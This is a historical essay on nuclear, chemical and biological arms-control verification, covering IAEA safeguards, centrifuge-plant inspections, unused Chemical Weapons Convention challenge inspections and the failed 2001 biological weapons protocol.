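The industrial states did not get everything they wanted. Japan proposed that the agency check only whether a state was operating its own accounting system, not whether the system's findings were right. The committee refused, and paragraph 7 lets the agency take its own measurements. Inspectors can make some routine visits unannounced (paragraph 84), and a state that keeps rejecting inspectors can be reported to the board (paragraph 9). If the agency finds a state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection beyond the strategic points (paragraphs 73 and 77). This normally requires the state's consent, though the board can demand urgent action.

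West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969, soon after Willy Brandt became chancellor, according to the National Security Archive's *West German Conservatives Feared Signing NPT Would Leave the Federal Republic “Defenseless”*. It did not ratify until 1975, after it and its neighbours had negotiated a special arrangement for Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, which already had its own inspectors. The Euratom states originally wanted the IAEA only to spot-check Euratom's work, but they settled for both organisations inspecting, with Euratom spending more time in each plant. Japan obtained similar terms and ratified in 1976. The IAEA's negotiators said these arrangements had purely technical grounds. Fischer's history calls this "a convenient fiction", because neither Japan nor West Germany would have ratified without the arrangements.

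### The centrifuge halls

Uranium enrichment was a harder case because the equipment itself was the main secret. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium compound so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall, leaving the gas in the middle slightly enriched. Pipes carry that gas to the next machine, and a connected group of machines is called a cascade.

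Operators of centrifuge plants wanted to hide the materials, bearings and speed of their rotors, but inspectors wanted to enter the centrifuge halls because an operator could rearrange the pipes to make bomb-grade uranium. Inspectors could not rule this out by measuring the declared cylinders at the door, because the operator could secretly bring in other uranium.

Secrecy also had a security purpose, because an inspector who learned how to build a good centrifuge could help another country to get the bomb. According to Fischer's history, a Pakistani scientist employed by a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment plant at Almelo had gone home with the plant's plans and a list of possible suppliers. The leak came from an employee, not an inspector, but it showed how valuable the information was.

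*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) describes how disagreements about access delayed a standard method for inspecting enrichment plants for more than a decade. The six countries with enrichment technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) began the project with the IAEA and Euratom in November 1980. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands could not agree on access even though they were partners in the same enrichment business. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make a separate deal with the inspectors for the plant at Almelo.

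Menzel reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that, after two and a half years of study, the participants chose what they called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors could ask to enter the cascade halls a few times a year, on dates the operator could not predict. The operator had to admit them within two hours, which was long enough to cover a dismantled machine but far too short to rebuild a cascade. Inside, they followed an agreed route and looked for changes in the pipework. They could also hold a detector against a pipe to measure the gamma rays from uranium-235 and check whether the gas inside was more enriched than declared. Outside the halls, they weighed and sampled the uranium going in and out.

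The inside of the machines stayed hidden, but inspectors could check how the cascades were connected, whether they contained highly enriched uranium, and whether the accounts balanced. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards* dates the decision to 4 February 1983 and notes that the rules were to apply equally to every country with the technology. This helped make the compromise acceptable, because no operator would have to reveal more than its competitors did. The details took longer to settle, and in PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants* an IAEA official recalls negotiating on the project in 1985.

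### Brazil's screens

In 2004 Brazil asked to hide more than the Hexapartite countries had. It was preparing to enrich uranium at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, to fuel its power reactors, using centrifuges its navy had developed. The government said the design was original and commercially valuable, and put up screens that kept inspectors from seeing the machines.

The IAEA had reasons to want a closer look at Brazil's centrifuges. Brazil had pursued enrichment outside safeguards in the 1980s, before it renounced nuclear weapons. By 2004 the agency was also investigating the black market in centrifuge designs that the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had created, and inspecting Brazil's centrifuges might have shown whether they drew on foreign designs. Brazil had little reason to welcome that comparison whether or not its design was original, so its claim of commercial secrecy was hard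 to test.

Brazil and the agency reached a compromise that autumn. Brazil reduced the screens so that inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections leading to and from the centrifuges, but the centrifuges stayed covered. Inspectors could confirm that no hidden pipe fed uranium in or drew it off, and they could measure what entered and left the plant. They could not examine the centrifuges' design, and had to infer from other evidence how much uranium the plant could enrich. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, said he was not worried that Brazil would build a bomb. Some outside analysts worried that other countries would ask for screens too. The plant opened in 2006.

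Brazil's objection was reasonable to the extent that partial screens could satisfy it. If Brazil had insisted on hiding the pipes as well, inspectors could not have checked how the plant was connected, and its secrecy would have looked much more like a pretext.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq showed how little INFCIRC/153 could do about material and plants that a state did not declare. Iraq had joined the treaty in 1969. Inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and saw the declared reactors at one end of the site. A high earth bank hid much of the rest, where Iraqi scientists did important parts of their weapons work.

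After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found that Iraq had been working on three methods of enriching uranium. According to Fischer's history, none of this secret work had used the material that Iraq declared to the agency, so the accounts of that material had balanced and given no sign of the bomb programme.

Even the fuel Iraq had declared was less secure than it seemed. The agency assumed that a state would need 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to make its first bomb, and it set the number of inspections by the amount at each reactor. Iraq had more than 25 kilograms in total, but less than that at either of its two reactors. If the agency had counted the fuel together, it would have inspected at least four times a year. During the Gulf crisis, Iraq's government planned to seize the fuel just after an inspection and make a single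 weapon, though Fischer doubted that the plan would have worked.

In his 2007 article, Fischer blamed two of the concessions made to industry, which limited safeguards to declared plants and inspectors to strategic points. Freer movement around Tuwaitha might well have exposed something. But the secret programme also had sites elsewhere, which inspectors could not have found by examining declared plants more thoroughly. They needed to know where to look, and governments had been unwilling to share intelligence with the agency. The agency also had the right to seek special inspections but had never used it at an undeclared place. Protecting commercial secrets was therefore only part of the reason for the failure.

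The agency tried to use that right in North Korea soon afterwards. North Korea said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, but the agency's analysis pointed to several operations. American satellite images showed two buildings that looked like undeclared waste stores. When the agency asked to see them, North Korea said they were military and refused. In February 1993 the board backed a special inspection, and in March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Using the right amounted to an accusation, and the agency could not force its way in.

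According to International Information Programs, a committee set up in June 1996 negotiated a new agreement, the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997. Under the protocol, states also declare uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask for access to a wider range of places, often with 24 hours' notice, and sample surfaces, soil or water to look for possible traces of secret nuclear work. A state can still ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets. These visits are meant to be an ordinary part of safeguards, so requesting one is less of an accusation than requesting a special inspection.

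Baker finds no known major failure of the combined system, whereas the older one repeatedly missed undeclared sites. That is encouraging, though the record would not include a programme that nobody has found. The protocol also binds only states that choose to accept it, and Brazil had not accepted it when it put up the screens at Resende.

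## Challenge inspections: proposed, narrowed and never used, 1984 to 2026

In 1993 North Korea refused an inspection that an international agency had the right to make. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed the same year, gave a stronger right to every member state. Any member can have inspectors sent to any place in another member's territory, and the accused government may not refuse. No member has ever used this right. The United States had first proposed it in a harsher form, and later did much to soften it.

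### The American proposal and the Soviet acceptance

On 18 April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, with a draft treaty banning chemical weapons. The draft required a state suspected of cheating to open any military or other government-owned site to inspectors within 24 hours of a request. Privately owned sites came under a weaker procedure. The Soviet delegation objected that the 24-hour rule covered nearly all Soviet industry but not most of America's, and in 1986 the United States extended the rule to private plants.

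Some Pentagon officials doubted that anyone could verify a chemical weapons ban, and many people involved in the talks believed that the inspection clause had been included because Moscow would reject it. Moscow did reject it for three years, but in August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the conference that his government accepted mandatory challenge inspections with no right of refusal.

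American agencies now had to think about what foreign inspectors might see in the United States. The armed services were developing secret aircraft, the intelligence agencies had closed sites, and the Energy Department ran the nuclear weapons plants. An accuser could name any of these places for inspection, though none of this work involved poison gas. Chemical manufacturers feared for their formulas and processes. Lawyers pointed to the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people and companies from unreasonable searches. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed a slower procedure that let the accused state negotiate which area would be inspected and what inspectors would see inside it.

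The United States also wanted to limit what could follow an inspection. According to *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Asada, 2006), it strongly opposed letting the member states' governing bodies rule on whether a violation had occurred. The final text only has them "address" the question. Asada writes that the United States preferred leaving a suspect under suspicion to having an inspection wrongly clear it.

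The American objection to the 1984 terms was sound, because the secrets were real and the draft did almost nothing to protect them. But most of those secrets already existed in 1984. The agencies objected much more strongly after 1987, which suggests that few of them had expected the inspections to happen.

### Listed sites in the missile treaty

A similar reversal took place within a few months in the negotiations for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In early 1987 American negotiators also asked for the right to inspect anywhere. They dropped the demand that August, after the Soviet Union had agreed to it and wanted the same access to American factories and to bases in Western Europe.

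The treaty signed in December 1987 limited short-notice inspections to sites that the two governments had listed. Each side could make 20 visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. These limited inspections were enough because both sides had promised to destroy every missile in the banned range by a deadline. Inspectors didn't need to work out how many missiles a country had left, since finding even one anywhere after the deadline, for example by satellite, would prove a violation.

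The Soviet plant at Votkinsk needed closer attention because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed and whose first stage looked much the same. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah, which had made motors for a banned American missile. Inspectors at both gates needed to know the size and type of the cargo, but not how the factory worked.

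A chemical treaty could not rely on listed sites in the same way, because ordinary chemical plants can make poison gas and satellite images cannot show what is in their tanks. Inspectors therefore needed some right to visit unlisted sites.

### Britain's practice inspections

From the late 1980s, British officials tried out challenge inspections on their own government and military sites. John Walker of the Foreign Office later summarised the results for an expert workshop in Washington, which Tucker (2002) recorded in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The main finding was that a host could give inspectors some access to any building, however sensitive, as long as it limited that access and prepared the site carefully.

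The hosts also learned from the trials how to deal with inspectors. They earned the inspectors' trust by being open about everything that raised no security concern, which helped when they had to restrict something. They could answer many questions with paperwork that domestic law already required. But when the hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected them of steering the visit.

The British tested the procedure at sites that held real secrets, so the tests were good evidence that a government could protect its secrets during an inspection. They were weaker evidence that inspectors would catch cheating, because the hosts had no chemical weapons to hide.

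Britain also tried to make inspections less insulting by proposing "ad hoc" inspections in 1989. Any member could have requested one at any site without alleging a breach. Asada reports that developing countries rejected the idea because it looked too much like a challenge inspection and would have brought more inspectors to their factories.

### From request to report

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997. Article IX sets out the right to a challenge inspection, and Part X of the Verification Annex gives the procedure. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employs the inspectors, and an Executive Council of 41 member states oversees its work.

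The accusing government sends its request to the council and to the OPCW's director-general at the same time. The request names the country, the airport or other point of entry, the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The director-general checks that the request is complete and must tell the accused government the site at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

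The council can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. Members who abstain or stay away in effect help the inspection proceed, and Asada concludes that almost any request would go through. China and many developing countries have argued that a challenge should come only as a last resort, after consultations. Article IX urges members to consult first "whenever possible", but "without prejudice" to the right to request an inspection, and Asada thinks this wording settles the legal point against China and those countries.

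Tucker and Asada give the main deadlines after that, counted from the team's arrival in the country:

| Deadline | What the accused government must do |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | Start recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | Propose another boundary for the site, if it rejects the one requested |
| 36 hours | Bring the team to the agreed boundary, or to its own proposed one |
| 108 hours | Give the team access inside the boundary first requested |

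The inspection may then last 84 hours, or longer if the accused government agrees. The 12 hours' notice and the 108 hours together give five days of warning, compared with one day in the American draft of 1984.

Whether five days is too long depends on what there is to hide. Making nerve gas leaves traces in reaction vessels even after thorough cleaning, and inspectors can sample air, soil and waste water from a strip 50 metres wide around the site's boundary. Documents or a small flask are much easier to remove. Until the inspectors arrive, the accused government monitors the site's exits itself, a procedure the OPCW considered "utterly lacking in credibility", according to Tucker. Once there, inspectors may search lorries leaving the site but not private cars. When dozens of vehicles left at a shift change during one trial at a chemical plant, the team concentrated on tankers and on lorries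 carrying drums.

The accused government can also propose a larger boundary than the accuser wanted. A larger boundary keeps inspectors further from the suspect building while they wait and gives the owner more places to hide things.

After the inspection, the team reports the facts it found and how much access and cooperation it received, and every member state gets a copy. The council reviews whether anyone broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the council can consider making it pay some of the cost.

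### How managed access works

Inside the boundary, the team and its hosts negotiate access to each sensitive building. The hosts may cover equipment, switch off screens, remove papers, or ask the inspectors to pick a few rooms at random. They must make every reasonable effort to show that anything they hide is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. At a pilot plant with a valuable new process, one inspector might walk through while the rest of the team waits outside.

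Random selection is good at finding some kinds of cheating and poor at finding others. The Washington workshop discussed an imaginary research laboratory with 15 rooms, of which inspectors could choose five. If the illegal work takes place in a single room, they have only a one-in-three chance of choosing it. Now suppose that the site is a row of 15 identical bunkers and that five contain gas shells. The chance that inspectors open five bunkers and miss all the shells is:

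(10/15) × (9/14) × (8/13) × (7/12) × (6/11) ≈ 0.08

They would therefore find shells about 92 per cent of the time. This arithmetic supports the view of some workshop participants that random selection was the wrong method for the laboratory.

Chemical analysis raises a similar problem. The inspectors' portable equipment compares each sample with a library of known chemicals, and "blinding" software can hide part of the result to protect trade secrets. At the strictest of its five settings, the software shows only whether the sample contains any of the most tightly controlled chemicals, such as sarin. The chemist then cannot tell whether the match is exact, or even whether the machine is working. The software also leaves out any substance that is not on the convention's lists, so inspectors using it would miss a newly invented nerve agent. Participants in Tucker's workshop preferred to let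 the hosts watch a full analysis instead. The OPCW also estimated that a team would have time to analyse at most five to seven samples on site.

Managed access protects secrets well and still lets inspectors find a production line or a large stockpile. It is much less reliable for detecting a small laboratory, especially if its owner applies the strictest access limits to everything.

### What Congress added in 1998

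The United States ratified the convention in 1997 and passed a law implementing it in 1998. The law lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The convention contains no such exception, so Asada concludes that using this power would put the country in breach.

The law also forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. Samples that might contain a new agent would have to go to an outside laboratory, and other members may not trust results from American laboratories alone. If the owner of a site refuses to let inspectors in, the government must obtain a criminal warrant, and according to Tucker's workshop a site with three unwilling owners would need three warrants. The warrants at least have a basis in the convention, because negotiators, at American urging, let governments take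 account of constitutional limits on searches when granting access.

The president's power to refuse is harder to justify. The managed access rules, which American diplomats had helped to write, already addressed the concern about military secrets, and Britain had found no building that needed a complete exemption. To that extent, the security argument was a pretext for keeping a veto. Congress still expected the inspections to work on other countries. A condition that the Senate attached to ratification requires the government to report on countries that break the convention, and this *Condition 10(C) Report* must list any steps taken "to initiate challenge inspections of the noncompliant party".

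### Why no government has asked

Mathews, in the same book as Asada, notes that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year. There had been none by 7 July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and no report of one had appeared by December 2026. No member had asked for an investigation of alleged use either, which is the convention's separate procedure for chemical attacks. The OPCW still trains inspectors for both procedures. Many members have not done their part of the preparations. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies for the teams.

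States have never requested a challenge inspection, even when they suspected a violation. Asada, writing mostly about the United States, argues that states fear finding nothing, facing a demand for an inspection in return and exposing their sources, and that they also want to protect relations with the suspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that challenges go unused when a great power backs the violator. All of these explanations are inferences, because governments rarely publish their reasons for not doing something. Accusations against Iran, Syria and Russia allow some comparison of the explanations.

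#### Iran

In 2000 the United States said publicly that Iran had several thousand tonnes of chemical agents. In January 2002 John Bolton, an under secretary of state, said that challenge inspections might sometimes be the best way to resolve such concerns. At the convention's first review conference, in 2003, the United States said that Iran had stockpiled several kinds of chemical agents and had probably made nerve agents. Iran denied the charges, and the United States never requested a challenge inspection.

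Tucker suspected that Washington did not want to reveal its intelligence. This is plausible even though the accusation was public, because a claim about thousands of tonnes reveals little, while an inspection request has to identify a site. Washington may also not have known where to send the inspectors, in which case they would probably have found nothing.

The United States also risked retaliation. In 2003 Iran answered the American charges by accusing the United States of breaking the convention, partly through the American law that implements it. If Iran had demanded an inspection of a secret American site, the president would have had to either admit the inspectors or confirm Iran's accusation by refusing.

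#### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared a stockpile for destruction. On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than a hundred missiles at three Syrian sites, 76 of them at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. They knew the locations of individual buildings well enough to target them, so they could have told inspectors where to go.

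Protecting sources is a weaker explanation here than in Iran's case, because a missile strike reveals which building is under suspicion, just as an inspection request would. Greengarden adds that thousands of videos had already shown the effects of chemical attacks. But the videos did not show what was inside Barzah, so the allies might still have had to reveal some intelligence to justify choosing that site.

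The possibility that inspectors would find nothing was a bigger obstacle. Under a separate council decision, OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah twice in 2017 and reported no sign of a violation. They had not seen every area, and Syria had five weeks' notice of the first visit. A faster inspection might have found more, but if it had found nothing, the case for bombing the site would have been much weaker.

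Greengarden is less convincing when he expects that the council would have blocked a retaliatory Syrian request as frivolous. The rule that makes an American request hard to block would have protected a Syrian one too. Blocking it would have taken 31 votes, so eleven members could have prevented that by voting no or abstaining.

Russia, Syria's ally, could not have used the council in The Hague to stop the inspection, for the same reason. Greengarden counts twelve council members that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes, which was enough to let a request through. Russia did have a veto in the UN Security Council, and had used it to block sanctions and to end the work of a joint UN and OPCW team that identified those responsible for attacks. A great power's protection therefore mattered mainly after an inspection, when it made any penalty unlikely even if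 the report was damning.

States also had an easier option than a challenge inspection: the fact-finding mission that the OPCW had created for Syria in 2014. The OPCW sent it to investigate Douma two days before the strikes. The mission found that chlorine had probably been used, but it had no authority to name the culprit. In 2020 another OPCW team held the Syrian air force responsible for earlier attacks. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) describes this as the organisation's first formal charge against a member.

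These missions investigated attacks, but they could not search the whole country for weapons that Syria had kept. In August 2025, after President Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen, its former chemical weapons experts told the OPCW about undeclared items at one location. Some of these might count as chemical weapons, according to the OPCW (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, in the first such work since 2014. Under Assad, a challenge inspection might have uncovered such hidden material, but only if the accuser had known where to look.

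#### Russia

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain asked the OPCW to identify the substance. In April Britain told its allies that Russia had produced and stockpiled small quantities of Novichok within the past decade. Challenge inspections are meant to find hidden stockpiles, but Britain did not request an inspection. With five days' warning, Russia could have moved a small stock almost anywhere. It could also have demanded a visit to Porton Down, the British defence laboratory. And Russia could protect itself from punishment without the help of another great power.

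Britain had argued for years that challenge inspections should become routine, which makes its restraint striking. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, from March 2026, accused Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" and supported OPCW technical help for Ukrainian investigators. In response to reports of chemical weapons in Sudan, Britain called on the Sudanese government to publish the findings of its own inquiry.

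Inviting the OPCW to the scene of a chemical attack is much easier than forcing an inspection on a suspected state. The host government consents, nobody has to search the suspect's territory, and samples from a poisoned person or contaminated street are likely to yield evidence. The OPCW has carried out such missions at the request of Germany and Britain, among others. But these visits can only establish facts about an attack that has already happened.

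The fear of finding nothing fits all three cases better than the other explanations. Concern about sources is most plausible for Iran. Protection by a great power does not explain why the United States failed to challenge Iran when it had the votes to proceed. Retaliation is a particular problem for the United States because of its own law.

### Whether an unused right still deters

The OPCW maintains that challenge inspections matter even if nobody requests them, and its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022) calls them a key deterrent. A government planning a secret plant must consider that another state could request an inspection at any time and that inspectors could arrive within days. It may decide to build a smaller plant, spend more on hiding it, or give up. Khrushchev made much the same argument in 1959, when he wanted only a few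 test-ban inspections a year.

The threat of a challenge inspection did not stop Syria from using chlorine and sarin after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, though no one can count the violations the threat has prevented. In the debate that Asada describes, Britain argued that inspections deter only if governments see them take place reasonably often. Tucker warned that the longer the right went unused, the more politically charged the first request would become and the more proof the accuser would need. India objected to making the inspections routine, comparing them to entering another person's house, and worried about abuse. The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging members to set a precedent for using the right.

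The threat of a challenge inspection probably has some effect on a government considering a large plant, because the plant would have to stay hidden for decades and its accusers might become more willing to request an inspection in that time. The threat should have much less effect on a government that expects its critics to keep refraining from such requests, as they have since 1997.

Several proposals would make the first request less of an accusation. Asada suggests that a country ask for an inspection of a friendly country's plant to settle a technical question. In 2000 South Africa proposed a purely technical inspection between the routine and challenge kinds, similar to the visits that the nuclear agency can make under its 1997 protocol. The draft biological weapons protocol of 2001 also provided for investigations, but negotiators never fully resolved how to approve them (Zanders,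 Hart and Kuhlau, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, 2002). For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically, without one government having to accuse another. At the OPCW, a member state still has to request an investigation. The director-general told the council in October 2025 that the organisation's staff cannot start one on their own (OPCW, 2025).

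## The biological weapons protocol and the states that weakened it, 1991 to 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors and no compulsory declarations. Its members have no right to demand inspections, whereas members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a strong right to do so but have never used it. From 1995 to 2001 about 55 governments tried to write a protocol, or supplementary treaty, that would add inspectors and compulsory declarations to the biological convention. The governments that did most to weaken the protocol included the United States and several that Washington suspected of having biological weapons.

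### Why the 1972 convention had no inspectors

In 1972 the Soviet Union still refused to admit foreign inspectors. The missile agreements of that year could rely on satellites instead, but satellites cannot detect what is growing in a laboratory. There was also no known stockpile to monitor, because the United States had already renounced its biological weapons and no other state admitted to having any (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, 2001). Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a member that suspected another of cheating could consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

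Biological weapons are also unusually hard to inspect for. Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation to the protocol talks until February 2001, writes in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that a few kilograms of agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and that equipment in a single room could produce that amount. Nearly all of that equipment has peaceful uses. A government does not need to keep a stockpile, since it can grow one from starter cultures within days. The convention therefore bans biological agents by purpose, allowing only types and quantities that have a peaceful justification, so an inspector who examines a fermenter still has to infer what its owner intends to do with it.

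Two discoveries reopened the question of how to police the ban on biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax had broken out near a secret military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and Moscow had blamed tainted meat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositary states, had done offensive biological work there. Iraq's biological programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments also finished the chemical weapons treaty in this period, which suggested that a better-policed ban was possible.

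### The expert study and the mandate

At a review conference in 1991, several governments wanted to start negotiating inspections. The United States blocked this, arguing that no international body could verify the convention. It agreed only to a technical study by a group of government experts, known as VEREX, which met four times in 1992 and 1993. According to FAS (1993), the experts listed 21 possible measures, assessed the strengths and limits of each, and looked at some in combination.

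Ward calls the experts' results vague and inconclusive. In *Allergic Reaction*, an article critical of American policy, Rosenberg says the experts concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the convention. Both descriptions can be true, because the experts had to say what was technically possible and could leave governments to decide whether it was worth the burden.

The Clinton administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verification but thought more openness would still deter cheating. In September 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate the protocol, with a four-part mandate. The first part, which the Western states wanted, covered measures to promote compliance. The second built on the voluntary declarations that members already exchanged. Russia insisted on the third, "definitions of terms and objective criteria". The Non-Aligned Movement, a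 group of developing countries that worked with China in these talks, insisted on the fourth, measures to carry out Article X of the convention, which promises exchange of biological technology for peaceful purposes.

The mandate also required the measures to be "as non-intrusive as possible" while still working effectively (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The group worked by consensus, so any participant could hold up the parts it disliked until it got the parts it wanted.

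The group met 24 times. From 1997 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft with the disputed words in square brackets. By early 2001 the negotiations had stalled, and on 30 March the group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, issued a 210-page "composite text" that kept the agreed language and proposed a compromise on everything else.

### What the composite text would have required

The text would have created an organisation of about 250 people, with an Executive Council of 51 member states. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* describes four ways the organisation's staff could have visited a site to check on a member: transparency visits, clarification visits, facility investigations and field investigations.

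The draft protocol relied on declarations. Each member would first have declared any offensive programme since 1946 and any defensive programme of the previous ten years. Every year it would then have listed its highest-containment laboratories, certain work with dangerous germs and toxins, certain production plants such as those for vaccines, and its larger biological defence facilities. It would have had to list laboratories one containment level lower only if they had more than 100 square metres of working space and did specified kinds of production or genetic engineering. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, expected a typical European country to declare tens of sites, whereas Britain had declared more than 150 under the chemical weapons treaty.

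#### Transparency visits

The protocol provided for routine inspections of randomly chosen declared sites, with 14 days' notice and no more than four visitors. The visitors could not take samples, only the host could operate their cameras, and the host decided what they saw inside. If the host wanted technical help, the team could stay up to two extra days to provide it. Many plants making drugs and antibiotics were exempt at least until the protocol's first review.

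The organisation could make 120 visits of all kinds a year, of which 60 to 90 would be transparency visits. No country would receive more than seven of these. Pearson and colleagues assumed 2,500 declared sites worldwide, so even 90 visits a year would cover only 3.6 per cent of them, or each site about once in 28 years on average.

Such visits would rarely have caught anyone, and their supporters did not expect them to. Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who thought that the best place for a cheater to hide a weapons programme was inside a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. The chance of a visit would push the programme into a secret site, which is harder to supply and more suspicious if discovered. Other countries reported 12 trial visits during the talks, and according to Rosenberg, all of them found that visits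 would increase confidence in compliance and that hosts could protect their confidential information.

#### Clarification visits

If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, another member or the organisation's director-general could ask for an explanation, first in writing and then at a meeting. If that failed, the director-general could suggest that the country offer a visit. If the country made no offer within 21 days, the Executive Council could vote to impose a visit, with seven days' notice. The host had the same protections as in a transparency visit. Members could also raise doubts about a site missing from the declarations, but the director-general could only ask the country to declare it.

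#### Investigations

Only a member state could request an investigation. A facility investigation was the protocol's equivalent of a challenge inspection. The host would get at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrived and would have to provide access within 108 hours of being notified. Up to 25 people could then work there for 84 hours. A field investigation would examine an area where someone might have used or released a biological agent. The team would have to reach the area within 48 hours of arriving in the country, and the investigation could involve 30 people and last 30 days.

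Both kinds used managed access, but the host made the final decision on what the team saw and could limit its time in any area. In a facility investigation, the host could also close sensitive rooms unrelated to the accusation and refuse sampling.

Tóth's compromise on who could stop an investigation was a different voting rule for each kind of suspicion:

| Suspicion | Whether the investigation goes ahead |
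|---|---|
| Biological weapons used on the accuser's own territory | Yes, unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
| Biological weapons used on another state's territory | Yes, unless a majority votes to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on the accuser's own territory | Yes, unless two-thirds vote to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Only if a majority approves |
| Banned work at a particular facility | Only if a majority approves |

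The composite text was much weaker than the chemical treaty in the cases where a government is most likely to be hiding something, which the last two rows cover. A challenge under the chemical treaty goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Under the composite text, an accuser would have needed 26 votes in favour, if all 51 members voted, to get inside a suspect laboratory.

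### Russia's definitions and thresholds

Most of the detail about Russian and non-aligned demands comes from Ward, who cites the numbered working papers. In July 1995 Russia proposed defining more than a dozen terms, including "biological agent", "hostile purposes" and "armed conflict". A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention simply because it did not know what the words meant.

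Russia also wanted threshold quantities, so that a facility holding less than a set amount of a germ or toxin would be presumed to comply. Thresholds make some sense for chemicals, which do not multiply. But a bacterial culture that doubles every hour can grow from one gram to a tonne in 20 hours, given enough tanks and nutrients. A government could keep a legal quantity for years and produce a weapon when it wanted one. Fixed definitions had a similar weakness. The existing ban depends on the purpose for which a germ is held, so it covers germs that nobody has yet engineered, which a closed list would not.

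Russia first proposed that only the Security Council could authorise investigations, which would have given Moscow a veto. It later suggested a long review by experts and an advisory body, which could not consider evidence from defectors, the source of much of what Western governments knew about the Soviet programme. Russia also opposed any investigation of suspicious outbreaks of disease. When the Americans replied that this would rule out investigating a case like Sverdlovsk, the Russian delegation returned to the story about tainted meat, at least three years after Yeltsin's admission.

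Russia's objections look mostly like a pretext. Ward infers that Russia was protecting a continuing weapons programme. He has no direct proof, and military laboratories keep secrets even when their work is legal, but ordinary secrecy doesn't explain why Russia wanted to exclude defectors' evidence or revive a false account of the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, a September 2001 editorial by Western experts in a specialist journal, reported that questions remained about three Russian military sites that had done offensive work in Soviet times.

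Tóth conceded little to Russia. He defined biological weapons in the convention's own words, turned the thresholds into a rule requiring defence laboratories to report roughly how much material they held, and kept outbreak investigations. In April 2001 Russia demanded their removal, and China supported it.

### Hurdles before an investigation

China, Iran, India and Pakistan wanted compulsory consultations before the organisation could act on a request for an investigation. The composite text already urged members to consult first whenever possible. Compulsory consultation would have given the suspected state more warning, which is more useful in biology than in chemistry because a steam steriliser can kill a culture in well under an hour.

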